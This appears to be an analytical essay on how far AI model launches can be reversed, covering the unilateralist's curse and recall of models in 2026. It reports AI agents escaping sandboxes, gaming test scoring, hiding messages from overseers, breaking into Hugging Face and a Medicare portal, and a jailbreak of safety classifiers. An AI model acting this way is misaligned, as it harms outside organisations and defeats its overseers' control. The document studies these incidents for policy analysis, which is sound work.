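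Even without a deliberate repeat, the people who misused a withdrawn model may soon find another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long groups without access to a model take to get an adequate substitute through theft, a rival's release or some other route. Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The paper studies models that developers withhold from release, but the same arithmetic applies to models they withdraw. If $\lambda$ is the rate and $\rho$ the decay rate, lack of access removes a share $\rho/(\lambda+\rho)$ of a group's future use. With $\rho$ at 0.5, attackers lose 34% of their future use and defenders lose 42%.

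Commey's model adds together the rates of separate routes. If rivals would relaunch the capability after six months on average, the attackers' rate rises by 2 per year, and withdrawal removes only 14% of their future use. These rates are assumed, not measured, but they show how a developer can fully control its own servers and still have a low recoverable share.

### Whether rational developers would correct for the curse

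In the worked example, each developer uses its own evidence correctly but ignores what it could infer from the others' decisions. A more careful developer would reason that its launch makes a difference only if the other four hold back, and that they are more likely to hold back if the step is bad. It should therefore judge the step as if it knew the others had decided against it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious an actor should be when others could take the same step. They assume that the true values of steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in each actor's estimates have the same standard deviation. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. The actors don't need to communicate, but each must know roughly how many others there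 are and trust them to follow the same rule.

If the five developers in the worked example all follow the best common rule of this sort, the results change considerably:

| Residual share (φ) | How sure each must be on its own evidence | Expected loss if the step is bad | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 0.52 | 95% | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.136 | 92% | 0.09 | 0.42 |

Better recall now always helps the group. In the earlier table, mediocre recall made the group worse off because each developer failed to think about the others.

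The correction for the curse is also larger when recall is good. It raises the required confidence from 91% to 97% without recall, and from 58% to 92% with φ at 0.136. When every developer is ready to act on weak evidence, four that hold back must have seen quite bad results, so their restraint is a stronger warning. A developer with good recall should therefore require about as much confidence as one that has no recall and ignores the curse. In this example, most of the loss comes from developers assuming they can ignore the curse when they can reverse a step.

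Recall also lets a developer act on the others' restraint after it has launched. If φ is 0.136 and one of the five careless developers launches while the other four face the same choice and do not, the chance that the step is good is under 2%. The developer should then withdraw at once, without waiting for harm to appear. In practice, it would need to find out why the others held back, because they may have seen a danger or may just not have had a model ready.

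Real decision-makers may not reason this way. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses an experiment, published by Holt and Sherman in 1994, in which buyers made offers to sellers. In the version with a winner's curse, fully rational buyers would have bid about 3.0 on average. The actual mean was 3.78, even higher than the 3.56 predicted for buyers who draw no conclusions from the sellers' behaviour. In a version without a curse, the mean bid was 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.0. Buyers could evidently work out a sensible bid except when that required them to infer something from another person's decision.

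Large companies have more time and expertise than subjects in an experiment. But launches of the most capable models are rare and differ from one another, so a developer gets few chances to learn the right correction by trial and error. Bostrom and colleagues think the full calculation will usually be infeasible, and they suggest simpler rules, such as a vote or leaving the decision to one member of the group.

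### Whether unilateral action has mostly been good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 post by David Hornbein, argues that the call for more caution is wrong in most areas. Hornbein lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who campaigned for doctors to wash their hands. He argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress, and that people who want to stop a particular action should point to the harms of that action. Where an action is dangerous, as with sharing weapons technology, he thinks the danger is widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

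Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might not have improved history. They suggest people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than the failures. They also note that the curse could have done net good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

The worked example shows how both sides can be partly right, because a long record of benefits from people acting alone is compatible with large avoidable losses. Even without recall or any correction, five developers acting alone get an average result of 0.09, so unilateral action does more good than harm. If they corrected for the curse, they would average 0.29. With good recall, careless developers average 0.17, but they would average 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5, if they decided by majority vote, with each still voting yes at 58%.

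Reversibility strengthens Hornbein's argument for some actions and weakens it for others. If hand-washing had turned out to be useless, hospitals could have stopped doing it with little loss, and everyone else would have learned something from the people who tried it first. Armstrong makes a related point about entrepreneurs. Most of their projects will probably fail, and the curse is a fair warning to each of them, but society still gains when they try. He thinks small companies have less need to worry about the curse than large ones because regulators are more likely to be able to remove a small company's products later.

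We can learn much less from the same record about steps that nobody can take back. When people can stop an experiment, a bad one does little harm and disappears while a good one spreads, so a history made up mostly of such experiments will make unilateral action look good. One reader replied to Hornbein that technology increasingly has global effects that nobody can reverse, and that safeguards against the curse should therefore become stronger over time. Another objected that every age has thought itself exceptional. Neither generalisation helps much in judging a particular AI launch without an estimate of φ, preferably from somebody other than the developer that wants to launch.

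## Assessing internal use and gated access

Internal use looks like the easiest step to reverse, because the developer runs the model on its own machines and has no outside customers to consider, so it can stop quickly and cheaply. If the model only writes text for staff to read, stopping it ends most of the harm. But many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with software tools. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, point out that agents have direct effects on the systems they connect to. Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken.

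### A pause in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company successfully recalled a model from internal use. Staff had been given limited access to the model, which could work on one task for hours or days. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment, then followed the benchmark's instructions to post the results on GitHub, a public site.

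After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can halt it. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no dates for the pause, but by 20 July 2026 access had been back for several weeks.

This recall caused little disruption because few people were using the model. The main burdens were probably their interrupted work and the effort of building the new safeguards. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, which supports Gans's assumption that people discover harm through use, although here a small group of users was enough to discover it.

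The evidence that the new safeguards work is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions and found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It judged everything they missed to be minor, and it reported no serious circumvention since access resumed. But on the day it published these results, its security staff found signs that agents in an internal test had broken into another company more than a week earlier. A few weeks without a known incident are therefore weak evidence of safety.

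The recall was also incomplete. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people working on the same benchmark had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, and a model from Anthropic produced one of them. The post described a harmless finding, a faster way to train a small language model. If it had contained working attack code, OpenAI would have closed it too late to keep that code from others.

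### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past both barriers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal research model that it never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

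OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway.

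The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI's ability to switch off its models did not limit this intrusion. Hugging Face detected it but did not know whose agents were responsible. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion a week later.

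Hugging Face could reverse only some of the effects. It replaced the stolen passwords and keys and rebuilt the affected machines, but it cannot make private data secret again once somebody has copied it. It also had to pay for much of the clean-up itself, including outside specialists. These costs belong in $K$, the cost of undoing a step in the earlier formula, but a developer that considers only its own costs will leave them out.

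A developer can end a single session at once, but it may need days to find every copy of a model that its own researchers are using. OpenAI began shutting down the test within hours of investigating the alert. It reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

Restoring the machines did not undo all the effects of the agents' earlier actions either. Agents had been leaving one another messages in a shared software store since May, and OpenAI cleared these messages when it rebuilt the store in early July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier messages were still in the store, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that training may have reinforced similar behaviour.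 On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Stopping one model would not have removed the material its agents had already left.

An internal test can also have weaker protection than a public service. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged this activity as unsafe. The experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, so the test was also not the kind of small trial that limits damage in Gans's model.

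The outside investigation confirms what the agents did but not how OpenAI responded. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and looked mainly at 7–13 July. The terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation from their review and let the company remove non-public information, though they report that it removed nothing else important without disclosing it. The dates when OpenAI noticed each problem therefore come mostly from OpenAI itself.

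### Discovery and disclosure

A breach of an Australian government website took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had repeatedly blocked it. The portal held totals rather than individual patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient data.

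Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at the agency responsible first saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

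The table counts days from the start of each event. It counts the Hugging Face intrusion from 11 July, although Hugging Face's own timeline begins on 9 July.

| Incident | Start | OpenAI discovers it | OpenAI tells the organisation affected | The public learns of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (at most 54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
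| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |

Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

A developer that discovers an incident can stop the model and prevent another, but the affected organisation can start repairs only when it notices the breach itself or somebody tells it. In the Medicare case, about four weeks passed between discovery and disclosure. If the agent had left a way back into the portal, an attacker could have used it during that time. OpenAI found no sign of continuing access, and the government has since switched the portal off, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026).

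The two discovery times give a first estimate of δ, the rate at which mistakes come to light. Their average is about 32 days, so δ is about 12 a year. This happens to match the one-month delay in the earlier examples, but two incidents are weak evidence. If detection times are exponentially distributed, as the formula requires, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 11 to 260 days. With $r$ at 0.9 and a decay rate of 0.5 a year, the residual share φ could then be from 0.11 to 0.34.

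The true average is probably longer than 32 days, because that figure includes only the incidents that somebody has found. The Medicare breach also casts doubt on the assumption of a constant detection rate. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach until the company reviewed old records, and without that review it might never have been found. Planting simulated incidents in the company's systems and measuring how many the staff find, and how soon, would give a better estimate.

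It also matters who discovers a problem. In late May, about two weeks after the first message, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the outage that the agents caused in early July did not know how significant this was. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signs could have led to a quicker response. If we count from the first message on 12 May to 20 July, detection took 69 days instead of 9, and the average of the two incidents rises to about two months.

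### How far internal use fits the one-shot model

These estimates of φ assume that a mistake does harm steadily for months or years. That is reasonable for the decision to keep using an unsafe model, which may cause one incident after another until the developer stops it. But a single intrusion is much faster. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running their first commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several systems in under 13 hours.

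Suppose that the harm from one intrusion fades at a rate of 0.5 a day, so that most of it occurs within the first few days. If detection takes nine days on average and recall would stop 90% of the remaining harm, φ is

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{1/9}{1/9 + 0.5} \approx 0.84$$

With the same nine-day delay, φ is only 0.11 for a steady harm that fades at 0.5 a year. For the intrusion, detection within an hour on average would lower φ from 0.84 to about 0.12. A monitor that can halt a session by itself is therefore far more useful for agents than a faster way to decide on a recall. Such a monitor will also interrupt harmless work, and OpenAI says it had to adjust the first version of its monitor to reduce these interruptions.

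Internal use of a model whose output only staff can see is far from the one-shot model. The same is true of an agent in an environment that really does isolate it. Stopping such a model ends nearly all of the continuing harm, and its developer has a good chance of noticing a problem first. (Theft of the weights is a separate danger.)

If a developer internally uses agents that can reach outside systems, or can break out to them, the first incident has to be assessed separately from later ones. The developer can prevent later incidents by stopping the model, so the decision is still largely reversible with respect to them. The first incident is close to the one-shot case. If it could itself be a disaster, being able to switch off the model afterwards should not make the developer any more willing to start the test.

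The harm also reaches beyond the company that took the risk. Hugging Face and the Australian government had no say in OpenAI's tests and did not know about them. Other developers are also unlikely to know when a rival starts a dangerous test, so they can't warn it, and it learns nothing from their restraint. When five developers can each start such a test alone, the figures for the unilateralist's curse apply even though none of them has released anything.

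Recalling a model from internal use may also become more disruptive. After the intrusion, OpenAI restricted how its models could run code and decided case by case which work could resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of workloads were still on hold at the time. A company that relies on its own models for research loses progress when it pauses them, so it may be slower to order a pause.

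### Gated access

Anthropic restricted access to the whole of Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier example of gated access. OpenAI restricts only GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions and offers the rest of the model more widely. Before the release, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework.

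A developer can withdraw access from some or all users, or disable a single restricted function. Disabling one function should make recall less disruptive, because customers who use the model for other work can carry on. The developer also knows who its users are and has far fewer to monitor than with a public service. It can require them to keep records and report problems, which should raise δ.

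However, any organisation with access can make a mistake on its own. Suppose that each has a 2% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, either through carelessness or because an employee sincerely thinks that sharing it will help. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 18% with 10 organisations and about 64% with 50. The unilateralist's curse thus applies to approved users as it does to developers. A developer that gives more organisations access gets more defensive work done but takes on more of this risk.

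Shared access is still easier to stop than leaked weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices. But the outsider may already have obtained something harmful, such as a list of security flaws in widely used software. The software's owners can reduce the harm by fixing the flaws, so the developer needs to warn them quickly as well as close the account. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took four weeks to give that kind of warning.

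Some of the good a gated model does also survives recall. A flaw that a defender has fixed stays fixed after the defender loses access. In the earlier example, withdrawing a model stopped 2.4 units of harm a year but also all 2 units of good, for a net saving of 0.4. If half of the good outlasted the withdrawal, the saving would be 1.4. That is more than the net harm of 1, so society would be better off than if nobody had ever used the model. This makes gated access for defenders unusually well suited to recall, provided they fix flaws before attackers get a similar model.

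Commey gives a condition for that. The chosen defenders must put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute, and before the developer releases the model to the public. Let defenders finish at a rate μ (mu), attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and public release follow after a time τ (tau). The chance that the defenders finish first is then

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

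Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year. If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4 a year, and a six-month head start succeeds about 74% of the time. If rivals would release a similar model after six months on average, λ rises to 2.95 and the chance of success falls to about 56%. Commey's model leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, so the true chance is lower. All these rates are assumptions, but a developer could measure μ by recording how long its approved users take to fix the flaws they find.

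Gated access can also keep out people who urgently need the model. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready before an attack, though it does not treat the episode as an argument against safeguards. A gated programme could meet the same need by approving security teams in advance. The developer would then have to avoid cutting them off during an emergency, which is another drawback of recall.

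Gated access is closer overall to a reversible step than to the one-shot model, especially when the approved users mainly find and fix flaws. It moves towards the one-shot model as the number of users grows or their agents gain more freedom to act on outside systems. For the most dangerous outputs, such as working attack code against systems that nobody can repair quickly, gating makes a mistake less likely but hardly any easier to undo.

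## Assessing public access through an API

A developer that offers a model through a public API can still switch the model off, but no longer chooses who uses it. A shutdown in June 2026 tested how much switching a model off can undo. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, disabled it for all customers on 12 June after an order from the US government, and restored access on 1 July.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

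Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are small AI systems that block requests for dangerous help. The safety of the launch depended largely on these safeguards.

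Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and then to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

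On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time they gave it 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic kept the model running. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's warning.

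The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to have a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American users could in principle have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

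A developer can withdraw a model from some users only if it knows who they are. Some weeks earlier, when Mythos was available only to users on a list, officials had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly.

Anthropic's other models, including the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had a fallback, but switching took work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that called the two models and disable or reroute it. Businesses also had to check whether their contracts and industry rules allowed the replacement. CEPA, a policy institute, points out that there was no transition period and that the shutdown hurt people defending computer systems.

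Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic resume offering Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main change, a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so users did not get quite the same product back. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and set up a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock.

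OpenAI's five-day rollback of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 went differently because OpenAI acted on its own evidence, without an order. It had the previous version ready, so nobody lost the service. Anthropic's shutdown was faster once the order came, but Anthropic had refused to start it. In both cases the technical work took a day or less, and noticing the problem or deciding what to do took the rest of the time. A developer that times only its shutdown procedure will therefore underestimate how long a recall takes.

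### Whether the danger justified the order

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was essentially a request to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable found some flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and says that several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

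Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the controls ended after a single safety filter was added, which would be a small change if the danger had been grave.

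The government gave little public justification for the order. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, and a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) repeats a claim by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would strengthen the case for the order, but nobody has confirmed it.

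A better argument for the order is based on what might have come next. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. On this view, the flaws Amazon found mattered less than somebody getting past the safeguards within days. Anthropic replies that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities), but it thinks someone will probably find one eventually. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

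The earlier worked example helps to show what the two sides disagreed about. There a good step was worth +1 and a bad one −10. Let $p$ be the chance that the launch was bad, and suppose that suspending the model stops half of the harm. Ignoring the cost of disruption, a suspension is worthwhile while it lasts if

$$0.5 \times 10\,p > 1 - p$$

which means if $p$ is above about 17%. An official who put the danger at 25% would have been right to suspend the model, and a company that put it at 5% would have been right to refuse. If existing models gave the same help, however, the launch did no extra harm by this route, and suspending Fable could not prevent any. On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about Amazon's finding. It is harder to say whether a short precautionary pause was unreasonable when officials had only just heard of it.

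A mistaken recall of a hosted model can be reversed. At a decay rate of 0.5 a year, a shutdown of about 18 days removes roughly 2.5% of a good model's total value. Some losses last longer than the shutdown. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users around the world that will be hard to repair. Japan's Sakana advertised a rival model as free of export-control risk, and the US defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models. If a recall drives users to models that nobody can recall, later mistakes will be harder to undo.

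### What outlasts a recall

As with the attack code in the earlier examples, users keep the answers the model has already given them. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a hosted model to write code for a missile guidance system. Recall also doesn't help the victims of an attack that has already happened.

A developer can limit this damage if it knows who received what. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it says this policy hurts its relationships with customers. Such records could help it warn the likely victims of an attack. But if it deletes them after 30 days, it will have little information about who is at risk when an attack is discovered six months later.

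People also remember how the safeguards failed. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique on Fable, but anyone who has learned the technique can try variations of it or use it against another company's model. The dispute spread the idea further, because Anthropic published an outline of the technique on the night of the shutdown. This spread is less worrying if the technique unlocks only routine help. It also helps defenders, since other developers can now test their own models for the same weakness.

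Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work an attacker has to do, and how easily people can find the technique. Publicity makes a jailbreak more dangerous by the last measure, even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

Distillation can do more than anything else to defeat a recall. A rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the first model's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic said that rival AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. Outsiders cannot easily check the number of accounts or who was behind them, because Anthropic holds the account records. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise says Anthropic has warned that laboratories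 such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities. Distillation is known to work, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but how much of any rival's ability came from Claude is much less certain.

Whether a recall comes in time depends on how long copying takes. Suppose a rival needs three months to collect enough answers. If the developer takes a month on average to notice, the rival has about a 5% chance of finishing first ($e^{-12 \times 0.25}$). If noticing takes six months on average, the chance is about 61%. Spreading the questions over thousands of accounts makes each account look more ordinary, which delays detection. Even an incomplete set of answers is of some use for training.

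Fable's safeguards also covered distillation. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic at first sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 without telling the user. Researchers objected, and on 11 June the company apologised and made the switch visible. A hidden switch is harder for someone copying the model to avoid, but it also gives honest users a weaker model without their knowledge.

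If a copier publishes its own model's weights, anyone can download some of the original model's abilities. This has part of the effect of an open-weight release, even though the original developer chose hosted access.

### Why a developer may not choose recall

Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after the launch, before many customers could have built much on it. Had it waited a year, businesses would have adapted their software to the model's behavior, and some would have stopped maintaining an alternative. But Greenberg Traurig notes that some companies' software switches to the newest model automatically, so those companies depend on it from the first day.

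Withdrawing a model can also reduce revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $183 million a day. If a tenth of that came from one model, withdrawing it for 18 days would put about $330 million at risk, though the actual loss would be smaller because many customers would switch to another Claude model. In its share prospectus, Anthropic lists the June shutdown among its business risks and warns that something similar could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

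The company had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Outsiders cannot tell whether he did so for commercial reasons or because he thought the model was safe, because both would have led to the same decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident". Anthropic may have been right this time, but its refusal fits the earlier prediction that the developer most confident in a step is the slowest to reverse it.

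Users can also become attached to a model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI could easily have kept GPT-4o switched off, but so many people protested that it gave paying customers the old model back within days.

Companies seem more willing to delay a model than to recall one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, although Amodei called the delays costly. Customers may be disappointed by the wait, but they have not yet built anything on the new model.

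A developer that wants to be able to recall a model can reduce this dependence from the start by keeping the previous model running and encouraging customers to test their products on both. It can also make automatic upgrades optional for the first few months, when serious faults are most likely to appear.

### Who else can order a recall

An outside authority can order a recall that the developer doesn't want, but its legal power to do so has to be secure, and the US government's power over hosted models may not be secure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the Fable order unprecedented. The Commerce Department treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees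 in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lawyers disagree about whether such a case should succeed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review essay is more doubtful. The export rules do not treat sharing the version of a program that runs on a computer with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though people can work out the source code from it. This weakens the argument, which the essay considers, that access amounts to handing over the technology because users can copy abilities by distillation. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. A developer that fought such an order in court might delay a recall by much longer.

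The European Commission has a clearer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls recall the strongest measure in the EU's AI Act and says the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before.

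The Commission began by sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. This should produce better evidence than Commerce had in June, but it will take weeks longer, which matters most if a disaster could happen in the meantime. An order limited to the EU market would also leave the model available elsewhere.

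Many customers reach a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than through its developer, so a recall has to cover all of these services too. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check whether any provider could still be sending their requests to a suspended model.

The threat of an outside recall discourages launches, unlike a developer's own ability to recall a model. Fortune (2026) suggests that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release because a similar order could cost it billions. This hesitation helps only if governments base their orders on how dangerous a model actually is. Otherwise developers will focus on pleasing officials. Each additional authority that can act alone also makes the wrongful recall of a good model more likely. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Such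 a process could use a shared scale to measure the severity of jailbreaks.

### How far public access fits the one-shot model

No single residual share (φ) fits every mistake with a public API. The ranges below are judgments based on a handful of cases, not measurements. They assume steady harm and the usual decay rate of 0.5 a year, and they leave out losses from disruption. The low end of each φ range combines the fastest detection and recall with the highest recoverable share.

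| Kind of mistake | Average time to detection (detection rate, δ) | Delay before recall (ℓ) | Recoverable share (r) | Residual share (φ) | Expected loss with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that ordinary users can see | 3 days to 1 month (120 to 12 a year) | 1 day to 1 week | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.06 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Hidden misuse, with no copy of the ability | 1 month to 1 year (12 to 1 a year) | 1 day to 1 month | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
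| Hidden misuse after a rival has copied the ability | 1 month to 1 year (12 to 1 a year) | 1 day to 1 month | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.71 to 0.94 | 0.41 to 0.54 |

The GPT-4o update belongs in the top row. Its fault appeared in ordinary conversations and ended when OpenAI withdrew the update, and users kept most of the benefit because they got the earlier version back. The Fable shutdown supports an estimate of about a day for the delay once someone with authority insists. The longer delays cover cases where a developer disputes the evidence or a regulator has to gather it. Fable can't be used to estimate δ, because it isn't clear that the launch was a mistake, or r, because nobody has shown what harm the shutdown prevented.

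A launch adds less harm if rivals would have developed the same ability independently. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by six to nine months. If a match for a dangerous ability appears after seven and a half months on average, whether or not the developer launches, the launch causes only the harm before that point. Its full harm falls to about a quarter, while φ in the middle row rises to between 0.32 and 0.86, so recall can undo a smaller share of a smaller harm. Harm from a copy made by distillation still counts against the launch, because without it the rival would have had nothing to copy.

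Public access is close to fully reversible when the fault is visible. Even at the top of its range, φ stays below 0.27, the level at which recall makes up for having five developers who can each act alone. When misuse is hidden, φ is usually above that level. The one-shot figure of 0.58 is nearly right once a rival has copied the ability, or for a single disaster when one conversation gives an attacker everything he needs. OpenAI's smooth rollback of a flattering chatbot should therefore give little reassurance to a developer worried about attack code.

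## Assessing open-weight release and leaked weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can remove the files from its own page, but it cannot delete copies that other people have made. The recoverable share, $r$, is therefore close to zero, and the residual share, φ, is close to 1. As a result, five developers facing a step worth −1 bear almost the whole one-shot loss of 0.58.

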